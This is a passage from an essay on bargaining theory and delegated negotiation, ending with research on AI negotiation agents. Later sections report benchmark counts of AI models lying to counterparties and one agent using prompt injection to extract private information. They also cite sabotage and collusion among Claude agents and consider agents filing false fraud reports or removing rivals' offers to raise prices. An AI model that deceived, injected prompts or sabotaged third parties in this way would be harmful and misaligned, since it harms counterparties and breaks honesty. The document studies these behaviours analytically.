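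Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, show that with richer contracts that everyone knows, any Pareto-optimal outcome of a game (one where no player can do better without another doing worse) can become the unique equilibrium. This could help when players acting separately do badly. Two firms that would otherwise flood a market, for example, might each pay their manager only for reaching an agreed profit. But when two parties divide 100, every split that uses up the whole amount is Pareto-optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine who will get more.

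Segendorff's own model shows how delegation can leave both principals worse off than having no negotiation at all. Two nations each have one unit of resources to divide between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as lower carbon emissions. A citizen's utility is

θ × ln(1 − own nation's contribution) + the two nations' contributions,

where θ is the citizen's taste for the private good. One citizen in each nation, the principal, chooses another citizen to negotiate on a fixed wage.

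In *weak delegation*, the principals decide what their nations will contribute if the talks fail. In *strong delegation*, the negotiators decide that too. The table gives Segendorff's results for two principals who both have θ = 0.2.

| Who negotiates | Negotiator's θ | Each nation's contribution | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (each principal decides alone) | – | 0.80 | 1.28 |
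| The principals | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.34 |
| Delegates with weak authority | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Delegates with strong authority | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.22 |

A negotiator with a high θ cares less about the public good and so loses less if talks fail. With strong authority, the same negotiator would also contribute less after a failure, which makes failure worse for the other nation. If one principal sent a negotiator with θ = 0.5 and the other negotiated in person, the first principal's utility would rise to about 1.38 and the second's would fall to about 1.10. Both principals are tempted to send such a negotiator, and when both do, each gets 1.22, less than the 1.28 they could have had without talks.

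In Segendorff's second model, the principals also decide how much power to delegate, and they give their negotiators all of it instead of choosing weak authority. An AI purchasing agent with weak authority might only report that talks with a supplier failed, while one with strong authority could also cancel existing orders from that supplier.

### The other side has to see the instruction

In these models, each side knows what kind of delegate it faces. If the buyer instead can't see what the seller's delegate gets for walking away, the buyer has to base its offers on a guess. If the owner then secretly raises that payoff from 0 to 40, the offers stay the same, and the delegate rejects every price between 0 and 40 that the owner would have been glad to get. Schelling called such a commitment a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it.

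In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) examines whether a hidden contract can commit a delegate. He finds that it can't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems between principal and delegate, such as motivating effort, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

Those conditions typically fail. Katz shows that contract terms written only to motivate the agent or share risk may then also commit the agent in its dealings with others. Suppose companies commonly cap what their purchasing agents can spend, to limit the damage from mistakes. A seller who knows this has some reason to believe an agent that says it can't go above $500, even though the companies didn't introduce the caps as a bargaining tactic.

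An AI delegate's walk-away payoff can come from its prompt or from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A prompt makes a poor commitment because the other side normally can't read it and the owner can change it between messages. An agent that says "my instructions forbid any price below 70" offers no more proof than a human who says the same. Showing the prompt doesn't solve this, because the owner can show one prompt while running another.

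Weights change less often, and other people can sometimes test them. A buyer with access to the same model could run thousands of practice negotiations and learn where it gives in. That might make a stubborn model about as visible as Schelling's bet, if the buyer also knows that the seller is using this model and hasn't overridden its behavior with a private prompt. A company whose agent negotiates for many customers would also have the insurer's reason to hold firm, since a concession to one counterparty could encourage all the others.

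But practice runs reveal weakness too. If the buyer discovers that the delegate accepts 5 for an item worth 100, the buyer will probably offer 5. An owner with a soft delegate therefore prefers secrecy, and an owner with a stubborn one prefers publicity. (A counterparty may reasonably draw conclusions from a refusal to allow testing.)

### When neither side knows the other's limit

So far the principals' true values have been common knowledge, and only the delegates' payoffs have been uncertain. But a buyer usually doesn't know the seller's reservation value. Both sides then have a reason to exaggerate, with or without delegates, and some good deals fail as a result.

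Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can fully prevent this. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own reservation value and the range of the other's. The ranges overlap, so a deal is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. No procedure can then meet all of these requirements at once:

- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller.
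- Both sides take part voluntarily and act in their own interest.
- Nobody outside the negotiation has to subsidise it.

A procedure that gets both sides to report their limits truthfully can be difficult to fund. Suppose the seller will accept no less than 40 and the buyer will pay no more than 60. The procedure could get a truthful report from the seller by paying the seller the buyer's limit, 60, because the seller's own report then has no effect on the price. It could likewise get a truthful report from the buyer by charging the seller's limit, 40. But then the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 60, so an outsider has to supply the missing 20.

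A standard example solved by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson in 1983 shows how large the loss can be. The buyer's and seller's limits are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Both sides submit sealed prices, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between. In the best-known equilibrium, a seller with a limit of 40 asks for 51.7 and a buyer with a limit of 60 offers 48.3, so they miss a deal worth 20. They trade only when the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's. The equilibrium captures about 84% of the possible gains, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised procedure does better in this case.

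The seller who asks for 51.7 behaves just like a delegate with an inflated walk-away payoff. Principals can't avoid the theorem by designing better delegates, because bargaining through delegates is itself a procedure that the theorem covers. A neutral AI mediator wouldn't solve the problem either if each side could still gain by giving it a false limit. Proof of the limits would help, because the theorem applies only while they are private. For example, a seller could show the buyer a binding offer from a dealer, although a seller without such an offer would rather say nothing.

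### Experiments with delegates

People bargain very efficiently face to face in the laboratory, while real negotiations often break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, attribute the difference to the fact that agents usually conduct real negotiations. In their experiment, inefficiency rose substantially when agents bargained for the principals. This could happen because principals commit their agents to overly rigid terms, but it could also happen because people understand each other less well when they bargain through someone else, so the rise in inefficiency alone doesn't show that commitment was the cause.

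Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was required or optional. They did not use their delegates to commit themselves, so commitment can't explain the gain. A plausible explanation is that responders were less willing to punish an unfair proposer because refusing would also hurt the delegate, who did nothing wrong. People may feel less sympathy for an AI delegate, which would shrink the proposer's advantage.

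Responders in the same experiment got a smaller share when they used delegation that the proposer couldn't observe. Proposers expected a responder's delegate to be more willing to accept tough offers. This is consistent with Katz's argument that a hidden instruction can't win better terms, but it also shows that people make assumptions about delegates they can't inspect. If people assume that AI agents are eager to agree, an owner may get poor offers even if their own agent isn't.

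In a related market experiment, *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners of two competing firms chose how to pay their managers. A manager with a bonus for sales should produce more than one paid only on profit. This benefits the owner only if the competitor then cuts back, which theory predicts, so owners should choose the bonus. They rarely made that commitment. The experimenters judged this rational because, when only one manager had the bonus, the managers didn't respond as the theory predicts.

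### Pay that depends on closing a deal

Delegates' contracts often set the walk-away payoff too low, as with the estate agent's commission described earlier. Buyers know this, which can lower the price even when the sale benefits the seller. Suppose a seller's true walk-away value is 40 and the buyer would pay up to 100. A delegate that earns a fixed percentage of the price, and nothing without a sale, bargains as though the seller's walk-away value were 0. Nash's formula then gives a price of 50 instead of 70, and the buyer gains the difference of 20.

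Commission also affects when the agent stops looking for better offers. Suppose a buyer offers $300,000 for a house that is worth $290,000 to the owner unsold. If the owner waits, there is a 90% chance of selling for $310,000 and a 10% chance of not selling. Before commission, the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 310,000 + 0.1 × 290,000 = $308,000, so the owner should wait. An agent on 3% commission earns $9,000 if the owner accepts now, but an expected 0.9 × 9,300 = $8,370 if the owner waits. The agent therefore prefers to accept, even before counting the cost of further viewings.

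Paying the agent 3% of $290,000, or $8,700, for an unsold house would correct the agent's choice. Waiting would then be worth $9,240 to the agent. But the agent could collect $8,700 by doing nothing, which is probably why owners don't offer such contracts. A 30% commission on any amount above $290,000 would also work. The agent would get $3,000 from accepting now and an average of $5,400 from waiting. The payment for an unsold house could stay at zero, because a sale at $290,000 would also pay zero.

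This contract requires the owner to know that $290,000 is the right number. Owners often ask the agent what their house is worth, and an agent with this kind of contract would earn more by persuading them to lower that figure.

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, tested whether estate agents use their better information to persuade clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly. They compared houses that agents sold for clients with houses that agents sold for themselves, where the agent keeps the whole price and bears the whole loss if the house doesn't sell. After controlling for the houses' observable characteristics, they found that the agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, but a client's agent on a 3% commission would get only $333 of that.

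The agents' own houses might also have been better in ways the data didn't record. A better kitchen could explain a higher price, but it doesn't obviously explain a slower sale. The two differences together fit an owner who waits for better offers. Agents might also find waiting easier than their clients, some of whom need to move by a certain date. Even if the commission is the cause, it encourages a quick sale both by paying the agent nothing for an unsold house and by paying only a few per cent of any increase in price. The comparison can't separate these two effects.

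Investment banks that advise companies on acquisitions have similar contracts. *Do Investment Banks Have Incentives to Help Clients Make Value‐Creating Acquisitions?* describes how they earn most of their fees from completed deals and very little from advice that leads to no transaction. Overpaying is a fairly reliable way to complete an acquisition. A bank earns least when it advises a client not to buy, though that may be the most valuable advice the client can get.

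*Investment bank market share, contingent fee payments, and the performance of acquiring firms* (Rau, 2000) tested two explanations of how these banks win business. The "superior deal" hypothesis is that clients choose banks whose earlier clients made good acquisitions, and the "deal completion" hypothesis is that a bank's role is mainly to get deals done. Rau ranked the banks that advised American acquirers between 1980 and 1994 and divided them into three tiers: the top five, the next fifteen and the rest. He analysed ordinary mergers separately from tender offers, in which the acquirer makes its offer directly to the target's shareholders.

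A bank's market share rose with the percentage of deals it had completed in earlier years. It had no relation to how well the bank's earlier clients had done after their acquisitions, even when Rau measured their performance over as long as ten years. In tender offers, where contingent fees were highest, the tiers compared as follows:

| Tender offers | First-tier banks | Second-tier banks | Third-tier banks |
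|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fees contingent on the deal | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| Deals completed | 86% | 75% | 74% |
| Median premium paid for the target | 56% | 58% | 38% |

The closest evidence on pay is how clients' shares performed after the deals. Rau found that in tender offers, the higher a bank's average contingent fees, the worse its clients' shares performed over the following twelve months, controlling for other known influences. He found no such relation in mergers, where only 55% of first-tier banks' fees and about a third of other banks' fees were contingent.

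Neither contingent pay nor high premiums alone can explain the differences between the tiers. Second-tier banks had a slightly lower contingent share than third-tier banks, yet their clients paid a premium 20 points higher and completed about the same proportion of deals. Clients' choices may explain part of the pattern, since a company determined to buy a particular target at almost any price might hire a leading bank and agree to pay it mostly on success. Rau points out that the deal completion hypothesis leaves open whether banks pick the targets or clients have already chosen them.

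Contingent fees might be a sign of quality, since a bank confident in its work has less reason to fear being paid by results. In tender offers, the first-tier banks' clients did earn higher returns when the bid was announced. But these banks completed about the same proportion of deals whether the market reacted well or badly, so there is little sign that they talked clients out of bad deals.

Reputation could still restrain a bank that advises clients to overpay. When a company announces an acquisition, its adviser's market value tends to move in the same direction as the company's, which suggests that investors expect a bank that gives bad advice to lose future business. An AI agent has a comparable incentive only if its developer adjusts its reward according to how the deals turned out. If the developer records only the completed deals and their prices, it can't tell which deals the agent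 should have refused.

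## Can an agent gain by making no agreement worse for the other side?

A seller can get a higher price by lowering the buyer's no-agreement payoff, without raising its own. In Nash's formula, x = (100 + d1 − d2) / 2, the seller's no-agreement payoff (d1) and the buyer's (d2) affect the price only through their difference. Taking 20 away from the buyer's payoff moves the price from 50 to 60, just as adding 20 to the seller's would. An agent rewarded for good terms therefore has a reason to look for ways to make failed talks worse for the other side.

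### Nash's model of threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to parties who can threaten each other. Each party first chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, and the two choices fix the disagreement point. The parties then bargain, and if they fail to agree, each must carry out its threat.

Suppose the seller could sue the buyer over an old dispute, which would cost the seller 10 and the buyer 20. Threatening to sue if talks fail changes the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (−10, −20), and the price becomes (100 − 10 + 20) / 2 = 55. The seller gains 5 without suing. In general, if carrying out a threat would cost the threatener c and the other side h, making the threat changes the threatener's share by (h − c) / 2, so the threatener gains whenever h is greater than c. If the lawsuit cost the seller 20 and the buyer 10, threatening to sue would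 lower the price to 45.

The buyer may be able to make the same threat. If both do, the disagreement point is (−30, −30) and the price goes back to 50. Each side does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten and neither gains. But each side now loses 30 if the negotiation fails. If one negotiation in ten fails for some unrelated reason, each side's average payoff falls from 45 to 42.

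Nash makes the strong assumption that threats are binding. Once talks have failed, suing costs the seller 10 and brings in nothing, so a buyer who expects the seller to act in its own interest can ignore the threat. A delegate that must carry out its instructions can make the threat believable, as Schelling's commitments do. The seller can also do the damage beforehand, for example by buying up the only competing item, so that it doesn't have to threaten anything.

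Whether a seller gains by making no agreement worse for the buyer depends on what kind of payoff the seller destroys. Under the outside option principle, a patient buyer's other offer affects the price only if it is better for the buyer than an even split. Suppose the buyer values the good at 100 and the seller has no costs. If the buyer could gain 60 elsewhere, the price can't go above 40, and removing that alternative raises it to 50. If the buyer could gain only 40 elsewhere, removing the alternative leaves the price at 50.

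The gain is probably smaller when the other side is a person. Subjects in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments responded about half as much as theory predicts to changes in either side's disagreement payoff. A response that weak would cut the seller's gain from 5 to about 2.5. The experimenters drew those payoffs at random, though, and people who know the other side lowered their payoff on purpose may concede even less or refuse to deal at all.

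### A proposer with a bad default

An agent can also profit from a bad no-agreement outcome that it did not cause. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a referendum on a public budget. An official, the *agenda setter*, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a default budget set in advance by law applies. The setter knows what voters want and prefers the largest budget that will pass, perhaps because the setter sincerely believes the service is important.

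Suppose a single voter decides whether a proposed budget passes. The voter's ideal budget is 50, and they dislike any other budget in proportion to its distance from 50. If the default is 20, the voter accepts any budget from 20 to 80, because 80 and 20 are equally far from 50.

| Default budget | Budget the setter gets | Distance from the voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
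| 40 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 (the default stays) | 10 |

When the default budget is below the voter's ideal, lowering it further leads to a higher final budget. Voters can therefore be better off if the setter may spend some money without their approval. If the setter can spend 40 without a vote, the final budget is 60, but if all spending needs approval, it is 100.

Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to a plan then before the US Congress to review agencies' budgets from zero every five years. The plan was meant to cut waste, but an agency with a popular programme could have used the prospect of a zero budget to get more money. They also describe a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for the new one, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever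 the old one's condition.

The setter has this power because nobody else can make a proposal. In Rubinstein's game, a voter who disliked a budget of 80 could have refused it and proposed 50.

A school superintendent also works for the voters, so here a delegate is using a bad default against its own principal. A human or software travel agent could do the same by showing a client only one flight, an expensive one, an hour before the last seats sell out.

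Oregon's school districts provided a test of the model. Without a vote, a district could raise only a default amount of tax, based on its 1916 spending plus 6% a year. For many districts the default was zero. Since it was unrelated to current spending, Romer and Rosenthal could predict that districts with a low default would spend more than otherwise similar ones. Spending could also be high because voters may not notice grants that their district receives from other levels of government. A 1982 working paper that Rosenthal co-wrote describes a statistical model of the Oregon referendums that estimates both this effect and the effect of agenda control.

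A later change in the law provides more direct evidence. From 1987 to 1990, an Oregon district that lost its vote could spend at least as much as in the previous year, without adjusting for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal's *The twilight of the setter?* found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This result matches the model's prediction, though other things may have changed in Oregon at the same time.

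Not every proposer uses its power. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, a study of school budget referendums by Romer, Rosenthal and Munley, found that large districts behaved more like budget maximisers. Small districts made proposals closer to the wishes of the median voter, who wants a bigger budget than half of the electorate and a smaller one than the other half. One possible reason is that superintendents in small districts have to face the voters in daily life, which an AI agent does not.

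### What a delegate could do to improve its terms

A selling agent whose reward is the price it gets could remove the buyer's alternatives if it can act outside the conversation. For instance, it could reserve a competitor's last item or report a rival listing as fraudulent. Under the outside option principle, this often wouldn't raise the price, but the agent usually can't tell which alternatives affect it and may remove them all. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes sabotage and collusion in experiments with groups of Claude agents, although those agents were not bargaining.

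A deadline can have the same effect with less effort. An offer that expires in ten minutes stops the buyer from getting another quote. If the buyer also believes it is the seller's last offer, the buyer gets no more than its no-agreement payoff. But the agent would usually do better to reopen talks than to lose the sale, so an experienced buyer may let the deadline pass to see whether it does.

The agent could also lie about its own alternative. A buyer who believes the lie will concede as much as if it were true. The lie harms the buyer only through worse terms, and it harms the seller only if the claimed alternative is too high. A seller who claims to have an offer of 60 will lose a buyer who would have paid at most 55.

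AI models sometimes lie when they negotiate. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 count the false statements of fact in negotiation transcripts, using both sides' private instructions as a reference. The count covered false claims about a party's own BATNA, invented facts (such as a boss who had refused a price) and false statements of the rules. Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32, compared with 16 for Grok 3 and 11 for Grok 4. Because these totals include every kind of lie, they are only an upper limit on lies about BATNAs.

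Most models lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 23 lies per 100 messages in negotiations over several issues and 50 in those over price alone, while o4-mini-high told 6 and 47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments about price rely on claims the other side can't check, such as costs, urgency and outside quotes.

A model that told one more lie per message than its opponent also got about 3 percentage points more of the surplus on average. That is a small gain for so much lying, and lying may not have caused it, since models that lie more could also differ in how hard they bargain. The judge's counts correlated fairly well with those of two human annotators (0.755), but eight judge models agreed only weakly with one another about lies. So the difference between 11 and 40 is probably real, but the one between 32 and 34 may not be. All of these models date from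 2025.

Some agents try to learn the other side's private information instead. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One agent tried to extract private information by *prompt injection*, which means writing text that gets another model to follow the writer's instructions instead of its owner's. An agent that learns the most a buyer will pay can ask for that amount without making threats. Yet warm, empathetic agents consistently did better in this research than cold, ruthless ones.

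### How hard Anthropic's agents press

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has published two experiments that compare hard and soft bargaining. In one of them, *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, some of whom had asked for aggressive negotiation. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher, and after accounting for this the difference was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. A stronger model helped more. A seller using Claude Opus 4.5 instead of the smaller Haiku 4.5 got $2.68 more for the same item, and a buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

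The second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books on behalf of employees in six offices. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander puts the ruthless agents' advantage at 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a sixth of the gain from upgrading Haiku to Opus. According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), some cooperative agents accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home. Part of the ruthless agents' gain may therefore have come from the others' restraint, and that part could disappear if every agent were ruthless.

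The people in these markets were colleagues with little at stake, so the results provide little evidence about what an agent could gain by damaging someone's alternatives. Anthropic also seems undecided about how hard an agent should press. Colliander relays a *Financial Times* report from October 2026 that the company was asking law firms how lawyers push a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome. The company had also explored having users sign a document stating the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment.

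### Measuring from a baseline without coercion

If both sides calculated the price from the original disagreement point, (0, 0), instead of (−10, −20), the seller would gain nothing by threatening to sue. But it is hard to say what would have happened without coercion.

In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing the proposed consequence with the normal or expected course of events. A threat would leave the recipient worse off than that, and an offer would leave them better off. But "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with what the owner usually does, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do. Nozick suggested using whichever course of events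 the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier wanted bargaining to start from a position that neither side had reached by making the other worse off for its own benefit. One of his reasons was that people who agree to something only because of coercion have little reason to keep to it once the coercion ends.

Both proposals depend on the parties being able to agree on what each was entitled to beforehand. This is easy in the case of the false fraud report, but much harder when a supplier threatens to end a discount it has given for years. Even if one party uses such a baseline, the other can reject it and carry out the threat.

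Even so, a developer can choose the baseline for its own agent's reward. A reward equal to the price gives the seller's agent 55 with the threat and 50 without it. Suppose that the reward is instead the agent's share of the surplus over the no-agreement payoffs as they stand after the threat. The seller's surplus is then 55 + 10 = 65 and the buyer's is 45 + 20 = 65, so the agent's share is 50%, the same as without the threat. The threat no longer pays, at least if the parties follow Nash's formula. But the damage to the buyer doesn't show up in the score either, so a developer would have to record it separately. (An agent with credit for repairing damage could also cause some first, a problem that recurs with side-effect penalties.)

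### Refusing in a way that makes threats unprofitable

A threatener has no reason to make threats if they leave it worse off on average. An agent could make threats unprofitable by refusing every offer it considers unfair, but then two honest agents with slightly different ideas of fairness would never reach a deal. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a softer rule, under which the agent makes some allowance for the other side's view of fairness, but never so much that the other side profits by insisting on it.

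With take-it-or-leave-it offers, this means accepting unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose the agent considers 50–50 fair and the other side demands 70. If the agent accepts 70% of the time, the other side gets 49 on average, slightly less than the 50 it would have got by proposing an even split. If the other side demands only 55, the agent can accept 90% of the time and the other side still averages only 49.5. When the two sides disagree only slightly about what is fair, they therefore lose a tenth of their deals instead of all of them.

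An agent that follows the rule gets 21 on average when the other side demands 70, but it would get 30 by always accepting. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if refusals deter such demands, which requires the other side to know about the rule and respond to it. A simple program that demands 70 from everyone won't respond. The agent must also refuse whenever the random draw selects refusal, even though accepting would be better at that moment, and a persuasive opponent might talk a language model out of refusing. The agent can also punish an honest seller if it underestimates the seller's costs and mistakes a fair price for a greedy one.

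Another weakness is that the agent needs an idea of fairness that threats can't influence. If it starts from the disagreement point (−10, −20), it will consider a price of 55 fair, and the seller's threat will have worked before the rule is applied. The *ROSE value*, which a researcher writing as Diffractor proposed in 2022, is a method of dividing gains that is designed so that parties don't benefit from threatening mutual harm. It assumes that the parties know one another's payoffs, which negotiators rarely do, and that they all accept it as the standard. Such methods also can't easily handle harm that benefits the party causing it. A seller that makes a small profit by buying up the competing items can say it would have bought them anyway.

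### Making failed threats less harmful

Some proposals accept that threats will occur and try to reduce the damage when someone carries one out. Tobias Baumann, a researcher on risks of extreme suffering, described one such method, called *surrogate goals*. Suppose criminals might threaten to delete a company's customer records unless its agent pays them. The company gives the agent the surrogate goal of protecting a worthless file, so that the agent treats losing the file as exactly as bad as losing the records. If the file is slightly easier to delete, the criminals will threaten to delete it instead. The agent pays as often as before, but when it refuses, the company loses only the file.

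For this to work, the criminals must know about the extra goal and believe that the agent will act on it. The company will be tempted to tell its agent to ignore threats against the file, and criminals who suspect this will go back to threatening the records. If the file is much easier to delete, more criminals may try, and the company may pay more often. Surrogate goals also don't help against a competitor who wants to harm the company, since that competitor would still choose the records.

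*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2022) studies a more general idea. Two principals jointly change their delegates' instructions so that neither principal can end up worse off than under the original ones, however the delegates play. Suppose the agents of two companies are in a dispute, and each can press its claim or give way. If both press, the companies go to court.

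| | Second agent gives way | Second agent presses |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent gives way** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **First agent presses** | 70, 30 | −40, −40 |

The companies agree that if both agents press, they will use a cheap arbitrator instead of a court, which leaves each company with 20. But they still reward their agents as though each company had lost 40. The agents face the same rewards as before, so they should behave the same way. If both press, each company gets 20 instead of −40, and nothing changes in the other three cases, so the companies don't need to estimate how often their agents will clash.

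Both companies do better if their agents don't act on the true payoffs. Without the arbitrator, the game has an equilibrium in which each agent presses at random about 22% of the time and each company averages 45.6. Adding the arbitrator while keeping the agents' old rewards raises the average to 48.5. If the agents instead received the true 20 for a clash, they would press about 67% of the time in the corresponding equilibrium, and the average would fall to 36.7. Although each clash would do less damage, both companies would be worse off because their agents would clash far more often.

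Each company also has a reason to cheat. If the other company's agent still presses 22% of the time, a company that secretly orders its own agent to press every time averages about 59. Each company therefore needs a way to verify the other's instructions, and showing a prompt is not enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that delegates play two games the same way if only the labels differ. Language models often react to wording, so an agent that reads "arbitrator" instead of "court" may press more even though its reward is the same.

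## Do today's language models turn down deals that are worse than no deal?

Testers usually create negotiations that a model ought to leave by giving a buyer and a seller private price limits and sometimes setting the buyer's below the seller's. If the seller needs at least $60 and the buyer can pay at most $50, every price is worse than no deal for at least one of them. Neither agent knows this at the start, so they have to discover it by bargaining and then quit.

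In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues used a case like this to screen models. They started with 326, dropped any that didn't reliably walk away, applied several other filters and ended up with 13. Their ranking therefore can't show how common the failure is.

Bergemann and colleagues kept the failed negotiations in their data. They took products from Craigslist and Amazon and drew each side's limit at random around past prices. For an item that has sold for between $100 and $200, the seller's limit falls between $60 and $90 and the buyer's between $40 and $210. The agents can message each other freely, but they make offers, accept, reject and quit only through separate commands, so a price mentioned in a message doesn't count as an offer. Talks last at most ten rounds, and no deal has a payoff of 0. The prompt includes an instruction to calculate the gain from a deal before deciding.

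Each of five models played both roles against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, 200 of which had no acceptable price, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

### Holding a limit under pressure

The models rarely accepted losing deals. When an acceptable price existed, every model did so less than 1% of the time. When none existed, buyers did so in at most 0.4% of cases, while sellers' rates ranged from 0% (OpenAI's o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1).

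But one buyer, o3, accounted for 50 of the 55 losing sales across all five sellers. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of the cases with no acceptable price, and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%. GPT-4.1's average over all five buyers, 2.3%, is exactly a fifth of 11.5%, so all of its losing sales in these cases were to o3, and the same is true of Gemini-2.5-Flash. Without o3 in the tournament, neither model would have sold at a loss in these cases, and the results would not have shown that a harder bargainer could push them below cost.

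Earlier models broke their limits more often. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell cars, electronics and houses, with instructions to reject any deal over the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%. Sellers mostly sold at a loss most often when the buyer could not afford the item. When the budget was 20% below cost, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss almost 18.5% of the time, and even o4-mini occasionally did too, though it never did at higher budgets.

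In that experiment, GPT-4o read the conversation and judged whether the buyer had accepted, so some of the violations may be misreadings. This could partly explain why o3 went over budget in 2.7% of cases there but almost never accepted a losing purchase in the later tournament, where acceptance was an explicit command.

The newest models look better still. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, introduced TERMS-Bench, in which the opponent is a program with known rules instead of another model. They ran 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through 1,800 negotiations each. In 600 of these, no acceptable price existed. Twelve models made no deals in those 600, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one.

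This record is compatible with GPT-4.1's 11.5%, partly because the program never accepts or offers a price beyond its own limit. When no acceptable price exists, a deal therefore requires the tested agent to break its own limit and go all the way to the program's. In the example of the seller who needs $60 and the buyer who can pay $50, a tested seller that drops to $55 has already broken its limit, but the program refuses and the benchmark records no false agreement. Two language models could reach a deal at $55, with each breaking its limit by $5.

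Qwen3.6-Plus broke a hard rule in 2.1% of its negotiations, Grok 4.20 in 1.5% and GLM-5.1 in 1.3%. These rules cover invalid moves as well as prices worse than the agent's own limit, so some of the breaches may not have been bad deals. However, Zhang and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 went past its limit when no deal was possible.

The program probably also exerts less pressure than o3. GPT-5.2 writes the program's messages, but only to word decisions the program has already made. After a few rounds, the program may walk away from an offer beyond its limit, which ends the talks before a weak agent gives in. TERMS-Bench also did not include GPT-4.1. The benchmark's near-zero rate is good evidence that recent models keep to a limit in ordinary bargaining, but weaker evidence about what they do against an opponent skilled at wearing them down.

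### When the agent has to calculate its limit

In all of these tests, the limit is a number in the prompt, and the agent only has to compare it with a price. A real principal's limit often depends on costs and uncertain sales. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer resells them for $60 each without knowing exactly how many customers will come. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment, and both have instructions to reject any contract with a negative expected profit.

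Suppose the buyer expects demand of 40 units, give or take 10, and orders 40. Demand will sometimes fall short and leave unsold stock, so expected sales are about 36 units, worth $2,160 at $60 each. A buyer that overlooks this might value the order at 40 × $60 = $2,400. If it then agrees to pay $2,300, it will lose about $140 on average while believing that it will make $100.

The study compares three tiers of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each negotiating against a copy of itself. The best tier never signed a contract that lost either side money, the middle tier did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the lowest tier did so in 19.2%. Most of these contracts came from the two models without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini-2.5-Flash, a reasoning model in the same tier, signed them in 2.9% of negotiations. The two non-reasoning models are also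 the oldest, so the difference may come from other improvements in training. In 79% of the bad contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. The rest were sales below cost, which are easier to avoid because the seller can detect them by multiplication alone.

GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that arithmetic was the main problem. It went over a stated budget in only 0.36% of cases in Zhu, Sun and colleagues' experiment, the lowest rate of the nine models, and it never made a false agreement in TERMS-Bench. But in a version of TERMS-Bench where a merchant must calculate its profit from the resale value, delivery costs, overheads and order size, 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money. A developer can fix much of this problem in a weak model by having ordinary code calculate the profit and block any contract below the limit.

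Measures of total surplus can hide such losses, because most of what the buyer loses goes to the seller. GPT-4o-mini's supply-chain negotiations still produced 84.6% of the highest possible joint profit.

### Leaving too soon

An agent can avoid every losing deal by never agreeing to anything, so a test also has to count the good deals the agent misses. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in only 52% of the negotiations where an acceptable price existed. The other twelve models reached one in 95% or more.

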